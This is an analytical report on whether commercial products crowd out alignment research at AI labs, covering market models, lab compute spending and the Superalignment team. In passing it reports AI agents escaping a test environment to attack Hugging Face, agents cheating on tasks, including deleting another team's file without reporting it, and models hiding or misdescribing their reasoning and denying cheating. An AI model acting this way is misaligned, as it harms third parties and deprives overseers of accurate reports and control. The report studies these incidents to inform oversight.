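Products are a good source of common failures, but a lab can also discover some of the most serious ones without customers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Those agents ran on unreleased models, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026).

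### A provider and ten travel agencies

Labs sell much of their output to companies that build products on it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this kind of market, with one AI provider and several competing firms. Suppose the firms are ten travel agencies that use the provider's model as a chatbot. The chatbot saves them money but sometimes gives customers bad legal advice, which hurts the agencies' reputations. The provider loses nothing directly. Events happen in four steps.

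1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over a fee.
3. Each agency decides how much more safety training to do with its own data.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

Everyone anticipates the later steps, so Tsoy works backward from the last one. An agency whose chatbot causes fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. In the third step, each agency therefore adds safety training until one more unit would cost as much as it saves. If that point is 8 units in total, and the provider's training is already worth 2 units to an agency, the agency adds 6.

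The provider's training is less suited to each agency's needs, and it has diminishing returns. Suppose n units of it are worth √n units to every agency, and each unit of anyone's training costs 1. The provider then saves the ten agencies 10√n in training of their own. If the two sides bargain equally well over a fixed subscription fee, the provider collects half of those savings but pays the full cost of its own training. It therefore maximizes

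5√n − n

and stops at 6.25 units. The eleven companies together would do best if it maximized 10√n − n, which requires 25 units. The provider gets half of the savings and does only a quarter of the training.

The chatbots end up equally safe either way in this example. With 6.25 units from the provider, each agency receives the equivalent of 2.5 units and adds 5.5. With 25 units, each receives 5 and adds 3. The provider's underinvestment raises the total cost from 55 to 61.25, because ten agencies repeat work that the provider could have done once. Underinvestment can also make the chatbots less safe if the agencies do no safety training themselves. In Tsoy's model, a provider invests less if it charges by use, as Anthropic generally does, than if it charges a fixed subscription.

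Competition among the agencies has the opposite effect. Each wants to be safer than its rivals, so they generally do more safety training than would maximize the industry's total profit.

Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and counts only accidents that cost the agencies money. Tsoy's formulas imply that neither the agencies nor the provider would pay for better safety training if it saved the agencies nothing. The agencies' costs would also not include any harm a misaligned AGI did to outsiders. Fines can make an accident expensive for the company that causes it, but in Tsoy's model, strict rules can also drive the provider out of the market.

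### Selling safety separately

Customers can also buy safety from someone other than the lab. Hobbhahn, in *The case for AGI safety products*, argues that some tools can both make money and reduce the risks from AGI. Hobbhahn leads Apollo Research, which is building tools to monitor and control coding agents, so he has a commercial interest in the argument.

He sets demanding conditions for a safety product. It should speed up safety more than capabilities and lead companies to deploy agents more safely. There should be a clear reason to expect it to help with AGI, and improving it for customers should also improve safety at the frontier. It must also be profitable. He thinks monitoring agents is the most obvious candidate, because many companies will want to know what their agents are doing, and a good monitoring system can be adapted to new kinds of failure. He notes that security accounts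 for 5% to 10% of spending on information technology, and says AI safety could become a similarly large market.

The case depends on lessons from today's systems carrying over to AGI, which Hobbhahn expects to be a scaled-up version of them with some further breakthroughs. It also depends on lessons from problems that many customers have, such as leaks of private data, carrying over to problems that mainly worry AI developers, such as a model that schemes against them. Hobbhahn concedes that a company can get "pulled sideways" toward short-term profit.

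One objection is that markets reward fixing failures that customers can see. A buyer can see the value of a monitor that stops a data leak every week. If the monitor could also detect a model plotting against its developer, the buyer would see no extra value until such a model appeared, so the seller has little reason to develop that ability. Good monitors also make companies more willing to use AI, which increases demand for stronger models. Critics made much the same objection to feedback training. If a lab that cared only about revenue would have built the same tool, the safety company has mostly saved the lab some work.

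### Whether buyers punish cheating

Cheating is a failure that customers can partly see. Gray Swan, one of the companies Hobbhahn gives as an example, began publishing its own safety tests on December 1, 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report this.

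| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures are imprecise. For example, the true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. Buyers may also care more about other failures, such as an agent following malicious instructions hidden in what it reads. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting such instructions.

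It is too early to know whether buyers respond to these results. OpenAI and Anthropic have the lowest cheating rates and large sales, but businesses may choose their models for other reasons, such as ability. Cheating fell from 14.1% to 4.1% between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, which could be due to customer complaints or Anthropic's own safety concerns. A more informative test would compare two models of similar price and ability to see whether the one that cheats less gains customers after the results come out.

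Customers can only punish cheating they notice. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported finding cheating in all of its capability evaluations. CyberScoop, a security news site, reported that the models failed to acknowledge the cheating and that, when users challenged them, the models described it as wrong less than half the time.

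Suppose an agent cheats on 60 of every 1,000 tasks and customers notice 20 of those cases. A lab could cut complaints to 10 by halving the cheating. Customers would be just as pleased if training accidentally taught the agent to hide its cheating better, so that they noticed only 10 of the 60 cases. Independent tests reduce this problem because testers can look for things that customers would miss. Gray Swan also keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data.

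Reducing visible cheating could still help with more serious problems. If a lab repairs faulty training environments because customers dislike cheating, the repairs may also prevent attacks on other systems, like the attacks in Anthropic's simulations.

### Work that nobody can check

Customers' willingness to pay for alignment weakens as a model's work gets harder to check. Anyone who asks for a short story about a frog can tell whether they got one. A company that asks an agent to rewrite its payment software may have to hire an expert to find out whether the agent did it properly. Even an expert may not be able to check the work of a system much more capable than any person.

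Feedback training has the same weakness. It depends on people recognizing good answers, so where they can't, it rewards answers that merely look good. The contractor who rates an answer and the customer who buys it can both miss the same mistake. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their approach did not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems, but they thought working on current systems was essential because it showed them which methods worked.

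Researchers already see early signs of the problem. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* warned that reinforcement learning could make a model's thinking opaque. Mills reports that the most advanced models inside the labs show a pattern of hiding their reasoning or writing misleading accounts of it. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully."

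People pay for some kinds of safety that they can't check themselves. Patients take drugs they could never test, because regulators require trials. Independent testers could create similar demand for aligned AI, and a lab with better results could charge more. But this works only for failures that testers can detect.

Of all alignment work, customers are therefore least likely to pay for research on supervising systems that people can't check. A lab that expects to sell such a system in a few years might still pay for the research in advance if it believes it can't release the system otherwise.

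### Models too unsafe to release

Defenders of product funding can argue that a lab earns nothing from a model too unsafe to release. The more the lab could make by selling a powerful model, the more it should be willing to spend on making that model safe. If this is right, product revenue gives labs a reason to do even the hardest alignment work.

The labs may already be in this position. In November 2026, more than two dozen sources told Mills about internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful unreleased models, and that researchers had not found a technical way to control these models. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

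The main reply is that a lab can profit from a model without releasing it. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. A lab could also use such a model in its own research, or build narrower products on it to sell for science or business.

Suppose a lab could earn $20 billion a year by releasing a model. If it had no other use for the model, making it safe to sell would be worth up to $20 billion a year. If it could instead use the model to improve weaker ones and earn $12 billion a year from those, making the strong model safe would be worth only the remaining $8 billion, less than half as much.

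Internal use can also be dangerous. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not for sale. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said the company had delayed part of a recent model's training to allow more security work.

The prospect of sales also gives a lab a reason to lower its standard for release. Employees who understood the possible consequences of releasing the models told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Such requirements strengthen the incentive to do alignment work only if executives keep to them when a delay is expensive.

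The reports do not show whether the labs spent too little on alignment earlier, and the labs might have lacked solutions even if they had spent much more. But the commercial incentive to fund alignment work is strongest when a lab has a valuable model ready and can't sell it, and that is late to begin research that may take years. A lab that started then could hire more researchers and give them more compute, but it would still have to wait for results, and it could keep using the model internally in the meantime.

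## How much compute and research goes to safety

The fifth premise is that growth in a lab's total budget does not make up for what alignment loses. To check this, an outsider would need to know how much a lab spends on research each year and how much of that goes to alignment. Anthropic has published its total spending on compute and an estimate of safety's share that covers a single week.

### One week in July

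On September 17, 2026, Anthropic estimated that safety work had taken about 6% of its AI research and development compute from July 13 to July 20.

A lab's chips run many jobs, or workloads, such as training runs, batches of experiments and tests of finished models. Estimating safety's share requires labeling each job and adding up the compute under each label. Gan points out that Anthropic's labels were best-effort. Anthropic wrote in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it plans and assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload."

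The 6% estimate covers safety work, not just alignment, so alignment's share was probably lower. But labels can also miss alignment work. For example, when a team repairs a training environment in which models had learned to cheat, the job could easily be labeled as model training. The estimate may also leave out safeguards that run on customers' requests, if Anthropic counts them as part of the service. It doesn't capture delays either. Anthropic has held back releases and limited the initial availability of some models so that safety measures could keep pace, which can reduce sales without using any safety compute.

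The company also cautioned that the share does not measure its total safety effort, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. If a researcher who studies finished models uses a third as many chips as one who trains new ones, 6% of the compute could support about 16% of the researchers.

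Even with perfect labels, one week of data could not show a trend. Suppose safety uses 6 units of compute every week and other research uses 94. If a large training run stops and other research drops to 44 units, safety's share doubles from 6% to 12% without any new safety work. The share might also rise in the weeks before a release, when a lab tests a new model heavily.

Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in February 2026 and about 26% by August. "Led" roughly means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised. Because the company's research was changing this quickly, a share of compute measured in July may be a poor guide to how it uses its chips in December.

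Anthropic expects its measurements to shift if labs coordinate to slow frontier development. It also plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations enough access to monitor the measurements. That access would help them check which work is labeled as safety, and repeated measurements would help show the trend.

### Paying customers use about a quarter

Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" that it allocates among research, model development, customers and internal use. Any of these uses could in principle displace safety work. But the company warns investors that its infrastructure may be poorly suited to its needs if they change, so the pool is probably less flexible than "fungible" suggests.

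Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and earned $16.286 billion in revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Serving customers cost about $2.4 billion, or 27% of the compute spending. Gan treats that share as the most that paying customers could have used, so at least 73%, or about $6.5 billion, went to everything else. For 2025, Gan puts paying customers' share at no more than 38%, leaving at least 62% for everything else.

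The $6.5 billion is well below the $9.7 billion that Kahn reported for research computing and infrastructure in the same six months. Kahn's figure is larger than Anthropic's entire compute expense, so it probably includes other research costs, such as salaries. Taking 6% of $6.5 billion rather than of $9.7 billion lowers the estimate of safety spending from about $580 million to about $390 million.

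Even $390 million may be too high, because the $6.5 billion also paid for free users and internal use. This also means the exact amount spent on capability research can't be determined. But free users would have to account for about 21% of all compute spending, nearly as much as paying customers, for the two groups together to match capability research. That seems unlikely at a company that sells mainly to businesses. Capability research therefore almost certainly competes with safety work for more of Anthropic's chips than serving customers does.

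Customers also seem to be getting less compute because of capability research. Their maximum share of compute fell from 38% to 27% while sales were growing rapidly, and Anthropic told investors that demand for compute had historically exceeded its capacity. Gan infers that the company sells less than customers would buy, and that it values a unit of compute used for research more than the revenue that unit would earn from customers.

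So if products displace safety work at Anthropic, they do so mainly by giving the company a reason to expand capability research. The accounts can't show how strong that reason is. As Gan notes, labs also value research for helping them stay ahead of rivals, and a lab with nothing to sell might want that just as much.

### A small share of a fast-growing total

Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure quadrupled from $1.39 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to the registration statement Gan cites. The table shows how safety compute would have changed if its share had been 6% in both quarters. It uses Gan's minimum shares for spending that did not go to serving paying customers (62% for 2025 and 73% for the first half of 2026) and treats all of that spending as research.

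| | Second quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure | $1,390 million | $5,560 million |
| Outside paying customers | $862 million | $4,059 million |
| Safety, at 6% | $52 million | $244 million |
| Other research | $810 million | $3,815 million |

Safety compute grows nearly fivefold, but its share of research compute stays the same because compute for other research grows at the same rate. Other research starts from a much larger base, so it gains almost $16 for each extra dollar spent on safety.

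Safety's share of compute a year earlier is unknown and may well have been higher. If it was 12%, safety spending started at $103 million and still more than doubled. Safety compute would have shrunk only if its share in the spring of 2025 was above 28%. These figures measure spending, not processing power, and a July estimate may not describe the spring. Still, the margin is wide enough that safety compute at Anthropic very probably grew.

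### OpenAI and the other labs

Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on compute to run its products. The figures came from documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024, so they relied on projections for the last quarter. The documents also listed a $1 billion charge for research compute whose cost OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted the full cost as $2 billion. Under that assumption, research accounted for 74% of the compute spending, compared with 69% if the cost was spread over one year and 77% if over three.

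OpenAI's spending on cloud compute rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that research and products each took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

| | Compute spending | Running products for customers | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | About 26% | About 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | About half | About half |
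| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | At most 38% | At least 62% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | At most 27% | At least 73% |

The two companies' figures are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI's customers include hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT for free, while Anthropic's include only those who pay. The changes over time are more informative. OpenAI's spending on compute for customers more than quadrupled in a year, to about $8 billion, and research's share of compute fell sharply. Research compute still grew by about 60%, as defenders of product funding would expect. But this is evidence only about research in general, because Epoch AI doesn't separate safety from other research.

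Safety's share of OpenAI's compute can fall even if the amount it receives stays the same, because OpenAI's total compute has grown quickly. Epoch AI measures computing capacity in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, and estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. If safety had started with 20% of that capacity and kept the same amount of compute, its share would have fallen to about 1.2%.

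For the other large labs, Epoch AI estimates total capacity but not how they divide it.

| Lab | Capacity in December 2025, in H100 equivalents | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
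| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Google DeepMind would be the most useful of these to know more about, because its parent company could pay for research out of advertising profits, but it is also one of the hardest to measure. Google and Meta use their chips for advertising, cloud customers and AI research, and Epoch AI can't cleanly separate frontier research from work that supports the older businesses. SpaceXAI, which includes Elon Musk's xAI, rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. When a lab rents out chips, its own safety work also competes for them with paying rivals.

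### What the labs publish

A lab's publications are easier to count than its chips. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, from January 2026, covers 59 posts on OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 on Anthropic's since 2021, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index since 2023. A language model used each title to estimate the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The author counted a publication as safety research if its safety probability rounded to one, then fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time.

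Safety's share of research rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic. If growing product revenue reliably pushed safety out of a lab's research, we wouldn't expect the rise at OpenAI, whose sales were also growing fast.

Both trends are weak evidence, however. OpenAI published about six of these posts a year, so relabeling one would change a typical year's share by 17 percentage points. The study also left out Anthropic's separate alignment blog, which carries many of its safety results, including work on detecting when models lie. The author also thought Anthropic's capability and product teams might simply be publishing more.

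A more serious problem with measuring effort by publications is that frontier labs rarely publish research that would help a rival build a stronger model, but have less reason to hide most safety work. A lab could move half its safety researchers to capabilities, keep their new results secret, and see little change in the share of its publications that are about safety.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected a larger sample of 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With help from a language model, they identified 1,178 papers about safety and reliability and sorted them into eight topics. They credited OpenAI with half a paper if half of the paper's authors worked there.

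Safety and reliability research made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the universities. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and their attention to problems such as bias had declined.

The companies published much less about harm from products already in use. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for terms connected with medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, copyright and similar concerns, and found them in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. The companies had nine papers on medical uses, compared with 53 from the universities, and six on behavioral risks such as flattery and persuasion. None of the behavioral-risk papers from either group covered addiction or the relationships people form with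 chatbots. Only four papers in the collection dealt with moderation and filtering, which every large chatbot relies on.

These results fit poorly with one version of the crowding-out argument. If products pull alignment researchers toward the faults of today's chatbots, we might expect companies to publish a great deal about how those chatbots harm people. Strauss and colleagues think commercial incentives discourage such publication, because findings about a product's harms can hurt sales and help people suing the company. They also attribute the emphasis on models before release to a philosophy, shared by many people at the labs, that puts catastrophic future risks first. Companies may still study their products' faults closely without publishing the results.

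The alignment category is also too broad to settle the matter. It includes training on human feedback, so a paper on making a chatbot more helpful and a paper on controlling a system smarter than its developers could both count as alignment. The 16% may also be too high, because the companies keep so much capability research secret. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's publications fell especially steeply between 2023 and 2024, and they suggest that competition and the company's work on Gemini were among the causes.

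### People's time

Safety work also takes people's time, which counts of chips and papers don't measure. Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents gives some idea of how scarce that time can be. In August 2026, a system that checks agents' actions before they happen blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions. A second system, which reviews completed work, flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, IT之家 reported. It sent people only the 50 or so with the highest priority.

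Doubling the compute for that second system might produce more or better flags, but it wouldn't give anyone more time to read them. The same is true of research that depends on a few people's judgment. A count of safety staff would therefore be useful alongside the 6%, if it recorded what people worked on and not just which team they were on.

### A direct test of crowding out

If the amount of safety work is what matters, Anthropic's figures count against the fifth premise. A donor-funded lab that gave safety 20% of its research compute would have needed almost $2 billion of compute in six months to match $390 million of safety compute over the same period. OpenAI's founding donors pledged half that in total. But if safety has to keep pace with capabilities, the figures look much less favorable to product funding, because other research may have received nearly 16 times as much compute as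 safety.

But neither comparison shows what effect products had. To measure that, outsiders would need quarterly figures from each lab for total research compute, alignment's share of it, and product revenue. The total would show the budget effect, and the share would help to show the substitution effect. The figures would have to count alignment research separately from safeguards and pre-release tests.

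If products crowd out alignment, alignment's share of compute and research should fall after product work becomes more rewarding. It should also fall further at a lab whose sales have jumped than at rivals whose sales have not, since all of them face much the same race to AGI. Unexpected changes in revenue would be especially informative. When OpenAI's revenue ran nearly 20% below its internal projections, for example, its leaders may have protected alignment's compute or moved it to whatever would sell soonest. Quarterly figures on alignment's share would show which they did, and would let outsiders check promises such as OpenAI's 2023 pledge to give alignment 20% of the compute it had secured by then.

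Dean and Larsen propose a system that could produce much of this information. Each company would log every job on its chips, including the chip-hours used and details such as the type of work, the model and the data. It would then publish totals for capability research and other uses. They designed the system to verify a slowdown in capability research, so it would need a separate label for alignment.

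It would also need to be more precise. Dean and Larsen think companies trying hard to cheat could defeat a basic version, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of a company's compute, the error would matter little for measuring capability research, which takes 66% in their example of an unrestricted lab. But safety work at Anthropic took about 6% of research compute and a smaller share of total compute, so the error could be larger than the amount being measured.

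## Cases where alignment and product goals collided

AI labs have cut, moved or delayed research several times since 2023, and critics have blamed the labs' products. But a lab may instead have been racing its rivals, or its leaders may have fallen out with the people running a team, so judging each case requires knowing why the lab acted as well as what it gave up.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

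In July 2023, seven months after ChatGPT came out, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the team had four years to solve the problem. It planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up that system's work. It would also train misaligned models on purpose to test whether its methods could detect them.

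Customers had little reason to pay for this alignment work. OpenAI promised to reserve 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" for it, whatever the product teams needed.

OpenAI closed the team ten months later. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more between reviews, but these people said executives routinely turned the team down. The team published an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the team's more ambitious ideas stalled for lack of chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

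One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. Suppose the chips that OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of computing a year. The pledge might have meant 20 units a year for four years, in which case the team would have been due about 17 units over ten months. It might instead have meant 20 units in total over the four years. The team would then have been due about 4 units in ten months if the total was spread evenly, or no more than 2 if it was to get 1 or 2 units a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year.

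A *New Yorker* investigation later put the team's share at 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. On the loosest reading of the promise, OpenAI may still not have broken it until it closed the team. It could also have counted other teams' work, because it had dedicated the compute to the problem and expected "many teams to contribute." The refused requests are better evidence than the percentage, because they suggest that the work had low priority however OpenAI counted the compute.

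Leike resigned in May 2024, within days of Sutskever. Leike, who was well placed to know, wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for compute and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." The compute his team didn't get probably went to capability research rather than to serving customers, because Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent nearly three times as much on research compute as on running products that year. OpenAI wanted capability research both for its next products and to stay ahead of its rivals.

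A governance dispute also contributed. In November 2023 Sutskever, who was on OpenAI's board, voted to fire Sam Altman as chief executive. The staff revolted, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never went back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team had more trouble getting compute after that, and sources said it had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. If so, the dispute didn't cause the shortage, though it may have made it worse and perhaps led to the team's closure.

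Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike that safety work had to keep rising "to match the stakes of each new model." They put more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical ways of making future models safe. This shifts alignment work away from the systems Superalignment was set up to study. The shift may partly reflect Altman's beliefs. Tech Brew reported that he told *The New Yorker* he was out of step with much traditional thinking about AI safety. In the model of a lab that divides its budget, a leader with such views places a low value on the kind of alignment progress Superalignment sought, and would underfund it even if the lab had no customers.

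Product pressure is easier to see in OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o, which it released the same month. Three people told reporters that some members of the safety team felt pressed to rush a new test for catastrophic risks to meet a launch date set by company leaders. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began, according to the Sun Journal. The company said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. It presented GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference, so competition with Google may have influenced the deadline as much as customer demand did. The deadline put pressure on pre-release testing, which is safety work but not alignment research.

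### Departures after Superalignment

Daniel Kokotajlo said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that about 16 of the roughly 30 OpenAI staff who had worked on AGI safety remained by August 2024. He thought people were "individually giving up" as the company turned toward products. He also described a chilling effect on publishing research about AGI risks, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was appropriate. OpenAI said it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems."

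Kokotajlo's count doesn't measure how much alignment work OpenAI lost. He tracked an existing group, so his count leaves out anyone hired later. He also said that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. Some of the work continued at other labs. Leike joined Anthropic to lead a similar team, and John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder on Goldman's list of departures, also went there. Products may therefore have pushed this work from OpenAI to Anthropic, which is also funded by products.

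OpenAI later closed two smaller groups with related aims. In October 2024 it closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. In February 2026 it closed its Mission Alignment team, which promoted the company's mission to staff and the public. Neither was mainly a technical research team, so closing them probably reduced alignment research only slightly, though both had given employees a reason to bring up alignment.

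More people left OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* lists the head of safety systems, the head of ethics, a former leader of AI safety teams, and Joshua Achiam, who had run Mission Alignment. It also cites a *Wired* report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were undergoing a messy reorganization, at about the time those models were breaking out of test environments.

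The reasons for the departures are hard to separate. OpenAI's chief revenue officer and former chief operating officer announced their departures in the same month, and Altman's deputy had recently left after a medical leave. If product pressure drove people out, they included some of the executives in charge of selling the products. Brockman was rebuilding the leadership to try to overtake Anthropic among business customers, and one source told Axios that the changes were a long-overdue removal of underperformers. A reorganization for commercial reasons can disrupt alignment teams even if nobody intends to shrink them.

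### ChatGPT and long-term research

Ten current and former employees said that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, a February 2026 Financial Times report carried by the Irish Times. OpenAI's researchers apply to executives for computing credits, and several people said that those who didn't work on language models often got none, or too few to test their ideas.

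The best-known person to leave was Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research who had led work on models' reasoning. He wanted to study how a model could keep learning from new data without forgetting what it already knew. People close to him said the company's leaders refused him the chips and staff for this. It was capability research, and if it had succeeded, it might even have made alignment harder, because a model that keeps learning after release can change after its developers have tested it.

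Tworek's case is therefore weak evidence that products displaced alignment, but it fits March's argument that organizations favor refining what already works over exploring. A simpler explanation is that the dispute was scientific. People familiar with it said that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, disagreed with Tworek's approach and thought the existing kind of language model was more promising. A lab funded by donors would also have to choose between research approaches, and might have made the same choice.

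The teams behind Sora and DALL-E, OpenAI's video and image generation products, also felt neglected. OpenAI favored one product over everything else, including its other products.

Andrea Vallone's departure bears more directly on safety work. She led research on how models should behave, and two people said the company had given her the "impossible" task of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. The product created this problem and may have made it harder to solve, since attached users are good for business. She moved to Anthropic and did not comment.

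Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the report's account, saying that long-term, foundational research still took up most of the company's compute and investment, with hundreds of projects that went beyond any single product. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that running products took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, unless Chen meant most of the research compute or counted training new language models as foundational research. Neither he nor the ten employees said how much of the research was alignment work.

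Race pressure and product pressure are almost impossible to separate in this case. In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT after Google released a stronger model. One former employee described the competition as a race to have the best model every quarter. OpenAI was racing for customers, and it had to show investors that it could earn enough to justify a $500 billion valuation.

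### Google and Meta

Google and Meta made enough profit from advertising that they didn't need AI products to pay for their research, but both reorganized it anyway. Google merged its Brain group with DeepMind in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that combining their talent and compute would speed up progress. DeepMind had spent years asking Google for more independence, partly so that one company wouldn't control AGI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had turned it down.

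A threat to Google's search business probably explains the timing better than any need for revenue from Gemini. The effect on alignment is less clear. DeepMind's researchers lost some freedom to pursue distant ideas and to publish, but the unit's main alignment team grew. The team's leaders, Rohin Shah and two colleagues, wrote in August 2024 that it had grown by 39% the year before and by 37% so far that year. In 2024 Google also moved some of its responsible-AI staff into the unit so that they would be closer to the people training the models. Xerox PARC's researchers had suffered from a lack of such closeness.

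Meta founded its fundamental AI research lab, FAIR, in 2013 under Yann LeCun, who let its scientists publish freely. As the company fell behind in language models, it gave more money and authority to separate groups that built them. In 2025 it created Meta Superintelligence Labs and hired researchers from rivals at enormous cost. That October it cut about 600 jobs across the new organization, including at FAIR, but spared the recently hired group training its next models. Alexandr Wang, who ran the organization, told staff that smaller teams would make decisions faster. In November, LeCun announced that he would leave to start a company and pursue a different approach to AI.

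FAIR's decline resembles what happened to physics at Bell Labs, except that Meta was still highly profitable. Its advertising profits did not keep it out of the AI race, and FAIR's scientists lost ground as a result. We can learn little about alignment from this case because FAIR had never made controlling future AGI a priority. Goldman noted that LeCun was among the researchers who considered such worries overhyped.

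### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied each new level of capability to a set of safeguards. The company promised to stop developing and releasing a model if it was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a complete rewrite that took effect on February 24, dropped that general promise. It kept existing protections but turned some stricter ones, such as security strong enough to resist most governments, into recommendations for the whole industry.

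Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, Anthropic will wait until its own precautions are as good as theirs. Neither promise applies when the race is close and at least one competitor can't make the argument.

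Anthropic's main reason was that if one lab stopped alone, the least careful developers would set the pace and the lab would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) added that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that one company might not be able to build the strictest safeguards. According to Semafor, an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

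Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old promise was weaker than many people believed. A footnote let the company lower its safeguards if competitors weren't meeting similar standards. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to announce that a model had crossed a threshold, because the announcement could trigger costly safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favorably, because they thought an honest policy was better than a promise the company would not have kept. They still expect dropping the promise to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks.

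Race pressure explains this case best, and a donor-funded lab with the same rivals could have given the same reasons. But relying on products makes pausing more expensive. A lab with an endowment can stop for six months and still pay its bills, while Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to compute and expects revenue from future customers to cover it. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that safety goals "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities."

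Anthropic gave up a commitment to restraint, but the rewrite did not require it to do less alignment work. Anthropic also added a public list of safety goals, including regular assessments of how Claude behaves, though it described these as targets rather than hard commitments.

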